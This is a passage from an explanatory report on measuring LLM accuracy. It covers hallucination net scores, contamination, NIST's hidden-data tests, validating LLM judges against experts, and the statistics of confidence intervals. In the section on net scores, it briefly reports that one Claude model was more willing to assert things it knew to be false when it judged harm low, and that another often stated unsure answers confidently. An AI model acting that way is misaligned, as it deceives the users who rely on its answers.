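A penalty also works only on a model that can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points to TruthfulQA, a test on which models repeat common human misconceptions. A model that is confident of a popular myth will state it whatever the penalty. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites some evidence that models can judge their own knowledge, from earlier work in which larger models estimated fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice questions were right. But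 Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart showing that the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4 matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after further training. That is a problem for the proposal, because the models people use have all had further training.

### What recent models score

Some developers already report results as this argument recommends. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and unsure, and calculates a net score by subtracting the incorrect from the correct. In April it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of that document, gives the results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions that models answer without web search. Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong and a net score of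 about 33. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 41% right, so the newer model was a large improvement in plain accuracy. But Mythos Preview answered about 87% of the questions, and nearly a third of those answers were false.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, contains a nearly exact example of the comparison between models A and B. Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower than Mythos 5's, by less than the margin of error, but higher than those of all other Claude models. Counting only correct answers would make Mythos 5.1 look like an improvement, even though the two models' net scores were about equal.

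Net scores leave out other ways of misleading people. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow a standing instruction to assert something it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported that the model often stated answers confidently when it was unsure. Such an answer earns a full point if it happens to be right.

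Outside tests now use similar rules. In its account of the Mythos 5 release, *Behold Mythos!* explains that AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, weighs the facts a model recalls against those it invents. Many questions in such tests concern widely known subjects, so a good score may be weak evidence that a model knows local facts. IMDA has been developing separate benchmarks for general facts about Singapore, for Singapore law and for general facts about Southeast Asia.

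Published scores can be hard to interpret. OpenAI noted in its September 2026 blog post on GPT-6 Astra that the scores were the maximum at any effort, meaning the best result across settings for how long the model reasons. A user normally gets one setting. Taking the best of several noisy results also raises the score, even if the model performs equally well at every setting. If a model's true score is 60% at each of five settings and each measurement has a random error of about two points, the best of the five will average about 62%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, told Fortune (2026) that the model's system card did not always explain its tests properly, and went on to discuss its internal hallucination benchmark. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also records corrected scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, which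 the company had first run with a wrong configuration.

### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. In June 2026 Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) listed that model at 91.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 95% on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real software. At scores this high, mistakes in the answer key start to matter as much as the model's own. If 4% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 96%, and a model that scores 99% was probably exposed to the key.

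Errors can also remain too common to ignore after a test is saturated. A chatbot that answers 1,000 customers a day and is right 95% of the time misinforms 50 of them. The usual response to saturation is to write harder questions, but a very hard physics exam does not measure how often a model gets a refund deadline wrong. Most chatbot users ask easy questions, and measuring a low error rate on those requires a large set of them.

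Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. It happens easily because developers train on text from the web, where researchers publish benchmarks and people discuss them. A contaminated model can repeat an answer from memory, and its score then overestimates how well it will do on new questions. Testers can check for contamination by rewording the questions without changing their meaning. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points in both law and ethics after the questions were reworded, the largest falls of any subjects.

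The researchers interpret the falls as a sign of memorized content. That fits the result, but a model can also do worse on unfamiliar wording without having seen the original question, and rewording can accidentally make a question harder. A better check uses new questions on the same subject, written after the model's training ended. The cause matters little to the shop, because its customers won't use a benchmark's wording.

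Testers can also prevent contamination by keeping the questions secret. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, the US institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. About 30 leading models typically answered around half of them correctly, and the best answered roughly 67%. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company held data back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test instead of the skill.

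### NIST's hidden test data

NIST announced AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on secret data, on 27 July 2026. Testing was scheduled to begin in August, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how well leading models do on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and measure.

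NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the three opening tests, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one model. A lower score is better on all three tests.

| Domain | Task | Trials | Measure | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Give the probabilities that a measurement plot shows two quantum dots (tiny structures that trap electrons), one or none | 641 | Mean squared error against experts' labels | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
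| Genomics | Decide whether a set of genetic variants in a small region has been identified correctly | 10,000 | Average of the two error rates, false alarms and misses | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show evidence of a public safety event | 3,000 | Weighted combination of the two error rates | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

The interval indicates how much the score might change with a different sample of questions. The genomics result shows why a score also needs a baseline. A model that answers "yes" every time makes no errors of one kind and every possible error of the other, so the average of its two error rates is 0.5. Flipping a coin also gives about 0.5. The tested model did slightly worse than that, and with 10,000 trials the gap is too large for chance to explain.

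This model appears in the results only as "Example Model 1", an openly available model from autumn 2025. It was the only entry as of August 2026, so the programme had not yet compared models. In its road map for AITE, NIST (2026) promises a leaderboard that names each model and gives the uncertainty of its scores. The road map sets out four phases but no dates, because the pace depends on capacity and interest. In the first phase, NIST will accept very few new tests and models. It eventually wants hundreds of tasks, and language processing is among the planned themes.

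NIST warns in its *FAQs* on the programme that readers should not expect similar results on new data or tasks, because AITE has few datasets so far. It adds that a result is not an endorsement. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part.

Keeping test data secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can often find wrong answers in a public benchmark by reading it, but only NIST and the data provider can check a hidden one. Hidden data offers less protection if a developer can submit many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, because every published score reveals a little about the test.

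## Automated graders and how they are checked

A reply to a patient who asks how to take an antibiotic can run to several paragraphs and be right in many different wordings, so a grader has to read it rather than just match it against an answer key. Experts can do this, but not at the scale of a modern test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI* describes sets of hundreds of open questions with replies of 100 to 400 words. Staff typically collect five answers to each question, so a set of 300 questions would produce 1,500 answers per model. The institute has an LLM grade every answer and experts, typically with PhDs, grade a sample.

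Multiple-choice questions would avoid the problem, but they are easier because a model can find the right option by ruling out the others. *Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier results on questions about UK public health guidance. The strongest models chose the right option more than 90% of the time, but none scored above 75% when they had to write the answer themselves.

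### Types of grader

IMDA compares three types of automated grader.

| Grader | How it works | Strengths | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Code applies a fixed test, such as an exact match | Cheap, and gives the same result every time | Misses paraphrases and unusual spellings |
| General LLM judge | An ordinary LLM receives the grading criteria in its prompt | Can grade open-ended answers at scale | Can change its grade between runs, favour long answers and make the errors it is meant to detect |
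| Fine-tuned judge | Developers train an LLM further to assess one quality, such as grounding | More consistent, and closer to a specific standard | Needs suitable training data, and may work badly on other qualities |

Repeating the grading reduces the variation between runs. UK AISI takes the most common of several grades and found that five repeats were often enough, with little gain after ten. Repeats don't correct an error that the judge model makes every time. If it wrongly treats five days as the correct length for a course of antibiotics, it will pass a reply with that mistake on all ten runs.

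The judge and the system it grades may well share such errors, since developers train LLMs on much the same text. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared long answers by LLMs and experts to questions about research on microbes and cancer. The LLMs' answers overlapped more with each other than with the experts' answers, and more than the experts' answers did with one another. This suggests that two LLMs are less independent than two people, though overlap does not prove shared mistakes, and another LLM scored it. A correct reference answer gives some protection, because the judge can then compare texts instead of relying on its own knowledge.

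Some researchers have also found that judges favour their own output. UK AISI found no evidence of this when it compared the share of answers that experts and the judge marked correct. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), also from UK AISI, presents a statistical model that separates such effects by predicting each grade from the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's length. If the judge's grades rise with length and people's don't, the statistical model attributes the difference to length, not quality. The examples use simulated data, so they show how to find a bias but not how large it is in real judges.

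### Grading with a rubric

A rubric sets out what an answer must contain and how that affects its score. In *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of scientific research skills, each question has a list of pass/fail items worth 10 points in total, and an answer succeeds if it earns at least seven. Adding up points can hide a serious error. If the length of a course of treatment is worth three of the 10 points, an answer that gets only that wrong still passes.

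UK AISI's long-form tasks use a stricter scale. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a method in which a model writes step-by-step instructions for a scientific job, usually more than 3,000 tokens long. One task was to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. Experts wrote a rubric with scores from 0 to 10, where each score requires everything the lower scores require and something more. The judge works upwards and stops at the first requirement that the answer fails. Instructions that score below 5 lack something essential, and those at 5 or above count as feasible. The judge also awards partial credits, so that the score reflects good work after an early mistake. It grades each answer ten times, and UK AISI reports the median.

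On the petunia task, the judge found 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI then gave a random sample of answers judged feasible to human experts, who lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. Often this was because the rubric required the answer to name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, but many answers proposed a generic one, which the judge tended to accept. An answer with a lowered score may still be feasible, so the true percentage is unknown, but 86% was probably too high under the rubric as written.

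The experts saw only answers that the judge had passed, so this check could not find good answers that the judge had failed. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that the judge fails good answers when they use a valid method missing from the rubric. The judge also sometimes credited answers with information they did not contain, and it could not check facts. Its grades correlated strongly with the experts' after several revisions of the rubric and prompt, but little of that work carries over to a new task.

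Rubrics also depend on who writes them. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people who independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases listed 10.7 criteria on average, and any two differed by an average of 3.6. More elaborate grading does not necessarily help. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, tested five ways of using a judge on four sets of expert-graded material, which included essays and biology answers. Giving the judge a single rubric worked best, cutting the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. The best judge did as well as a small group of non-experts for less than a thousandth of the cost, though the researchers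 still advise checking judges against experts in the subject.

### How a judge's errors distort a score

Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a chatbot answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the judge passes 57 of the correct answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones on average, so the chatbot scores 65%. A better chatbot with 90 correct answers scores 87.5%, from 85.5 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. The real gap of 30 points between the two chatbots shrinks to 22.5. Only a system that is 80% accurate gets the right score from this judge.

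The error follows a simple formula, which a tester can reverse. Let a be the true accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge passes (the true pass rate) and f the share of wrong answers that it passes (the false pass rate). The observed pass rate p is then

p = a × t + (1 − a) × f = f + a × (t − f)

Solving for a gives

a = (p − f) / (t − f)

For the weaker chatbot, this is (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.60, and for the stronger one it is (0.875 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.90. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

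The tester has to estimate t and f from answers that both people and the judge have graded, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected score. If the tester puts f at 25% when it is really 20%, the weaker chatbot's corrected score falls to 57%. Dividing by t − f also magnifies random error, by a third when t − f is 0.75 and tenfold when it is 0.1. Lee and colleagues considered a weaker judge, with a true pass rate of 90% and a false pass rate of 30%. They calculated that, for an observed score of 30%, about 200 human-graded answers were needed to get a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) less than 10 points wide.

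*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to results for 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers of scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 decided whether the two points in each pair were similar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it recognized 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94. The correction used those rates and assumed that they were the same for all 65,704 pairs.

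That assumption can fail badly when testers compare two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLMs grade the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, t − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same pass rates, which is tempting because it saves human grading, put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a tie.

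### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average score directly and needs no pass rates. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the judge grades every answer and people grade a random sample. The formula, which appears in *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for testing AI in businesses, amounts to this:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the sample

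Suppose an AI judge passes 1,400 of a medical chatbot's 2,000 answers, or 70%. Pharmacists grade a random 200 of them and pass 132, or 66%. The judge passed 146 of the same 200, or 73%. Because the judge scored the sample 7 points higher than the pharmacists did, the corrected score for all 2,000 answers is 63%. The pharmacists' grades alone would have given 66%, but the judge's pass rate was three points higher on the sample than overall, which suggests that the sampled answers were slightly better than the rest.

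The corrected score can be more precise than the pharmacists' grades alone. If the judge and the pharmacists disagreed on 22 of the 200 answers, the corrected score has an expected random error of about 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 for the pharmacists' grades. Without a judge, the pharmacists would have to grade about 380 answers to match that. The gain disappears if the judge is poor, in which case a refined version called PPI++ gives the judge less weight and relies more on the human grades. In Fiedler's biology test, with separate human labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

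The method also depends on a representative human sample. Suppose a chatbot is 90% accurate, and a tester who wants enough mistakes to study builds a sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. A judge that passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones passes 87.5% of all answers. On the sample, it passes 57.5% and people pass 50%, so the method subtracts 7.5 points and reports 80%, 10 points too low. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this bias because it treats correct and wrong answers separately. But if people grade only short answers and the judge is more lenient with long ones, both methods give wrong estimates.

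Neither method can settle a disagreement between experts. Both estimate the score the human graders would have given, so the "corrected" score would change if another pair of pharmacists graded differently. Testers usually combine several ratings into one "gold" label for each answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that the answers or the grading criteria are often ambiguous, and that a single label then hides real disagreement.

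### How often judges agree with experts

Automated graders agree with humans most often on short factual answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that a grader and a human annotator agreed on 98% to 100% of them, depending on the type of question. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a grader was right about 92% of facts in short answers and 94% in long ones, on a test of 500 facts. *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents' memory, found a grader to be 92.7% accurate on 300 answers. In all three, the grader judged whether an answer, or one fact in it, was right, which is easier than grading a whole page of advice.

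The overall agreement rate can also hide a bias in one direction. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge wrongly failed 10.8% of all the answers, often because they left out detail, and wrongly passed 0.9%. As a result, it passed 62% of the answers, while people passed 72%. UK AISI's judge was too lenient on the petunia task, so testers can't assume that judges err in a particular direction.

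Raw agreement between graders is misleading when most answers are good. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement and is calculated as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If two graders each pass 90% of answers and agree on 85%, their kappa is only 0.17.

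Two human experts and an LLM judge (OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B) separately graded 100 answers about public health, and Feldman and colleagues calculated kappa from the grades. An answer was faithful if it was grounded in the official guidance, and factually consistent if the parts relating to the guidance were accurate and kept its meaning.

| Criterion | Between the two experts | Judge and expert 1 | Judge and expert 2 |
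|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Factual consistency | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

The judge agreed with the experts on faithfulness about as well as they agreed with each other. On factual consistency, the criterion closest to accuracy, its agreement with them was little better than chance. The experts agreed only moderately with each other on this criterion, so part of the problem is the criterion itself. *EnterpriseVal* proposes using a measure for decisions only if the human graders' kappa is at least 0.6, and otherwise rewriting the rubric. Factual consistency would fail that test. These results come from one judge on 100 answers, and a stronger model might do better, but a good result on faithfulness doesn't guarantee one on accuracy.

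### What the institutes recommend

The institutes' guidance agrees that testers should check automated judges against human judgements. *Best Practice*, which members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished by July 2026, recommends doing this on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics, measuring their agreement, and applying prediction-powered inference. It advises evaluators to keep logs from both the judge and the tested model, and warns that automation can lead testers to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to measure. IMDA similarly advises companies to use LLM judges to supplement expert judgement, not replace it, especially when the stakes are high.

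When UK AISI tests a system that is much more capable than earlier ones, or comes from an unfamiliar family of models, it typically checks its automated judge by having experts grade 50 of the system's answers for each set of questions. Fiedler's biology result, in which the same judge was far worse at grading one model than the other, supports repeating the check for each model. Fifty answers can expose a bad judge, but they are too few to measure a good judge's error rate precisely. If 10 of the 50 are wrong, each wrong answer that the judge passes adds 10 percentage points to its estimated false pass rate.

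Readers of a test report can judge its scores only if they know how its automated grader performed when checked. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks evaluators to state whether they validated an automated grader against people or another grader. Those who did should report the level of agreement, and those who did not should briefly explain why.

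## The statistics of a test score

A chatbot that scores 70% on a test may not be 70% accurate, even if the answer key is right and the grader makes no mistakes. Its score would change on a second run, because the model draws its words at random, or if the tester had written other questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) shows how to account for each kind of change. The report, NIST AI 800-3, came from CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory in February 2026.

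### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected accuracy on exactly the questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a shop tests its chatbot on 200 questions about refunds. The owner needs benchmark accuracy to know whether a software update has made the chatbot worse at those 200 questions, and generalized accuracy to know how well it will answer the different questions customers ask next month. The average test score estimates both, but with different margins of error. NIST's *New Report* says that evaluators often report one percentage without saying which they mean.

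Let n be the number of questions, k the number of times the model answers each one, and p its chance of answering a particular question correctly. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. Averaging n × k independent answers reduces the variance:

variance of the benchmark estimate = average of p(1 − p) / (n × k)

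The generalized estimate has this error too, plus the error that comes from having tested these questions and not others. That part depends on how much p varies between questions:

variance of the generalized estimate = (variance of p between questions) / n + average of p(1 − p) / (n × k)

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

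Suppose the shop's chatbot answers each of the 200 questions five times. Its chance p of answering correctly is 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the other half, so its expected score is 70%. The average of p(1 − p) is (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. Dividing this by the 1,000 answers and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.3 points, which makes the benchmark interval about ±2.6 points. Each p is 0.2 away from the mean of 0.7, so the variance between questions is 0.04. Dividing that by 200 and adding it to the benchmark variance gives a standard error of 1.9 points, which makes the generalized interval about ±3.8 points.

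| Test | Total answers | Benchmark interval | Generalized interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 run | 200 | ±5.7 | ±6.4 |
| 200 questions, 5 runs | 1,000 | ±2.6 | ±3.8 |
| 200 questions, 20 runs | 4,000 | ±1.3 | ±3.1 |
| 200 questions, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 0 | ±2.8 |
| 1,000 questions, 1 run | 1,000 | ±2.6 | ±2.8 |

Extra runs can't bring the generalized interval below about ±2.8 points, because they add no new questions. With 1,000 answers, asking 1,000 questions once gives a narrower generalized interval than asking 200 questions five times. But good questions take expert time to write, while reruns need only computing, and a single run can't show whether the model answers a question consistently.

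In practice the tester doesn't know p and estimates it from s, the share of correct answers to each question. For generalized accuracy, she divides the standard deviation of the 200 values of s by the square root of 200, which covers both sources of error. For benchmark accuracy, she averages s(1 − s) and divides by n × (k − 1). Using k − 1 instead of k corrects for a few runs understating the variation, but it requires at least two runs. A common shortcut is to treat all 1,000 answers as if they came from different questions. It gives ±2.8 points, which is too narrow for generalized accuracy.

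IMDA advises companies to compute confidence intervals from repeated runs and treats narrow ones as a sign of more trustworthy performance. An interval based only on variation between runs applies to benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy. If the shop ran 50 questions 20 times each, with the same mix of easy and hard ones, the interval would be ±2.6 points for benchmark accuracy but ±6.1 for generalized accuracy.

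*Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test with only 37 questions, shows the same problem in real data. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, and the total uncertainty of a single run, including the choice of questions, was 0.17. Because variances add, the choice of questions alone accounts for about 0.15, and averaging five runs would reduce the total only to about 0.15. The comparison with humans added a third source of error, because only five people took the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the researchers were 95% confident only that it was at the 86th or higher.

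### What NIST found in 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks. According to Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. BIG-Bench Hard consists of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite has general-knowledge questions in several languages.

NIST compared three ways of calculating an interval. The simple-average method divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The regression-free method uses several runs of each question, as in the formulas above. A generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) fits an equation to all the results. In NIST's chart for GPQA-Diamond, all three methods gave similar scores, but the simple-average method's intervals for benchmark accuracy were much too wide. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were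 valid but still the widest, followed by those from the regression-free method and then the GLMM.

Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Suppose a second chatbot scores 74% on the shop's 200 questions, again with five runs and a similar spread. For benchmark accuracy, the margin of error on the four-point gap is ±3.6 points, so the second chatbot is better on these questions. For generalized accuracy, the margin is ±5.3 points if the tester treats the two scores as unrelated, so the gap could be chance. But both chatbots answered the same questions and probably did poorly on many of the same ones. Comparing their scores question by question removes the effect of that shared difficulty and brings the margin closer to ±3.6 points.

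NIST also estimated how hard each question was for the 22 models, and GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. Questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had nearly the same median difficulty. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, testers can't rely on the writers' labels to sort questions into easy and hard sets for models.

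The researchers also separated variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. Models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more between questions. The pattern was reversed on the fallacies.

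At a fixed average score, the variance between answers to the same question and the variance between questions add up to a fixed total, so one can rise only if the other falls. For an average of 83%, the total is the variance of a single answer, 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. More runs narrow the generalized interval if all of this variance lies between answers to the same question, but only more questions narrow it if all of the variance lies between questions.

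### How a generalized linear mixed model works

In its simplest form, a GLMM describes every answer with one equation. If pᵢⱼ is the chance that model i answers question j correctly, then

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aᵢ + bⱼ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On the right, aᵢ is the ability of model i and bⱼ is how easy question j is. The equation is "mixed" because it treats each model's ability as a fixed value and each question's easiness as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The software estimates the width of the curve from the data.

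For the shop's chatbot, a is about 1.1, and b is +1.1 for the easy questions and −1.1 for the hard ones. The log-odds are 2.2 on an easy question, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of a correct answer. They are zero on a hard question, which gives a 50% chance. An update that doubled the odds everywhere would raise the easy questions from 90% to 95% and the hard ones from 50% to 67%. In the equation, this is the same improvement for both, although the gain in percentage points is about three times as large on the hard questions.

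On a question of average difficulty (b = 0), the chatbot has a 75% chance of being right, but its accuracy over all the questions is 70%. To get generalized accuracy from a GLMM, the software therefore has to average the chance of a right answer (p) over the whole range of difficulty instead of using its value at b = 0.

The narrower intervals require more assumptions. One is the bell curve, which the shop's test violates because its questions fall into two clusters. The simple equation also assumes that a question hard for one model is hard for all, though researchers can add terms to relax this. NIST found that GLMMs matched the regression-free scores when the equation suited the data. It also notes that evaluators can check some of the assumptions, and that a failed check can expose a flaw in the benchmark.

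To estimate generalized accuracy, all three methods make the larger assumption that the questions resemble a random sample from some wider population. Nobody drew GPQA's questions at random from a list of all graduate-level science questions, because no such list exists. How far the result applies beyond the test is therefore a matter of judgement, which the interval doesn't reflect. The interval also doesn't account for wrong answer keys or contamination.

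Other researchers have begun to use GLMMs in similar ways. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives every prompt its own term because the researchers ran each prompt several times and under several conditions. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses separate terms for the model, the question and the paper to analyze language models' answers to yes/no questions about 200 research papers. The researchers found no evidence that four of the models differed from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but this does not show that they were equally good.

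Both papers also adjust their results for the number of comparisons they make. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a difference.

### HiBayES and small samples

These interval formulas fail when the sample is very small. If a chatbot answers ten different questions correctly out of ten, the standard error is zero, as if its accuracy were certain to be 100%. Tests of agents often have few results, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents the UK AI Security Institute's method for such cases, which uses the same kind of equation as a GLMM and fits it with Bayesian statistics.

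A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible accuracy before the test. It combines the prior with the results to get a posterior, which gives those probabilities after the test. Suppose the prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After ten correct answers out of ten, the estimated accuracy is 92%, and there is a 95% probability that the true accuracy is above 76%. The probability that it is at least 95% is only 43%, so a shop that requires 95% accuracy should keep testing.

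The usual objection is that the choice of prior is subjective, and this choice matters most when data are scarce. If the tester starts with a prior equivalent to ten earlier answers, half of them wrong, the estimate after ten correct answers is 75% instead of 92%. After 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000, the two priors give almost the same result. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a stated prior can at least be criticized. They recommend mild priors that a modest amount of data can override, and advise simulating results from the prior first to check that they look plausible.

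"Hierarchical" refers to the structure of the data, in which runs are grouped by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader subject. HiBayES uses data from related groups when estimating results for each one, which is known as partial pooling. Suppose the chatbot scores 80% overall but only 40% on five questions about warranties, and its accuracy on different topics typically varies by about 10 points. Partial pooling would estimate its accuracy on warranties at roughly 70%, because five questions are weak evidence. With 200 warranty questions and the same 40% score, the estimate would be about 43%. This makes the owner less likely to overreact to a few bad answers, but if the chatbot really is poor on warranties, the pooled estimate hides much of the problem until she collects more data.

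In a first demonstration, Luettgau and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated the model's accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the answers would give about 78% overall, because most of the questions were about reasoning, whereas HiBayES gave about 66%, the midpoint of the two scores. The midpoint is better if coding and reasoning matter equally, but a tester could also get it by averaging the two scores. The interval around the overall estimate is more useful, because it was wide enough to cover both scores and so showed how little two subjects reveal about overall ability.

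The HiBayES paper also criticizes the t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, because its paired version needs equal numbers of questions in each group. But coding and reasoning questions don't come in pairs, so a tester would normally use the unpaired version, which allows unequal numbers. The paper uses the unpaired version in its second demonstration, which compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. GPT-4o did better on one coding test and one reading test according to both the t-test and HiBayES. On the coding test, the HiBayES intervals were 47% to 53% for GPT-4o and 34% to 40% for Claude. The two methods should agree when there are thousands of answers, so this comparison is little evidence of how they compare on small samples.

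The third demonstration used GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten runs per task and model. On most tasks, a model either passed all ten runs or failed all ten. This pattern violates the usual assumptions about how success rates are distributed, so the researchers chose a version of the equation that gives each task its own success rate. With results this consistent, more runs of the same tasks would add little to an estimate of generalized accuracy.

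HiBayES also has a questionable rule for deciding whether two models are equally good. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that models differ if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and that they are equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose one model's interval is 60% to 62% and another's, from a much smaller test, is 40% to 80%. Under this rule, the models count as equivalent, although the second could be 20 points worse. A tester would do better to calculate the posterior for the difference between the models and the probability that it is small enough to ignore.

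The software is free, and the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* describes it as designed for logs from Inspect, the institute's testing framework. Small samples can also be analysed without Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a tool that takes the conventional approach, although the paper concedes that one of the intervals it recommends leans towards the Bayesian approach. It considers reporting no uncertainty, or running statistics on an LLM judge's uncorrected scores, much more dangerous than choosing the wrong school of statistics.

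### How many questions a test needs

Power analysis tells a tester, before the test, how many questions it needs. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists, and 80% is the usual target. For a 95% confidence level and 80% power, the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

where the variance is that of the difference between the two models on one question. Suppose the shop wants to know whether a new chatbot that is 75% accurate beats the old one at 70%, and each chatbot answers every question once. If they answer separate sets of questions, the variance is 0.21 + 0.19, and each chatbot needs about 1,250 questions. If they answer the same questions and only one of them is right on 15% of these, the variance is about 0.15 and 460 questions are enough. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many questions.

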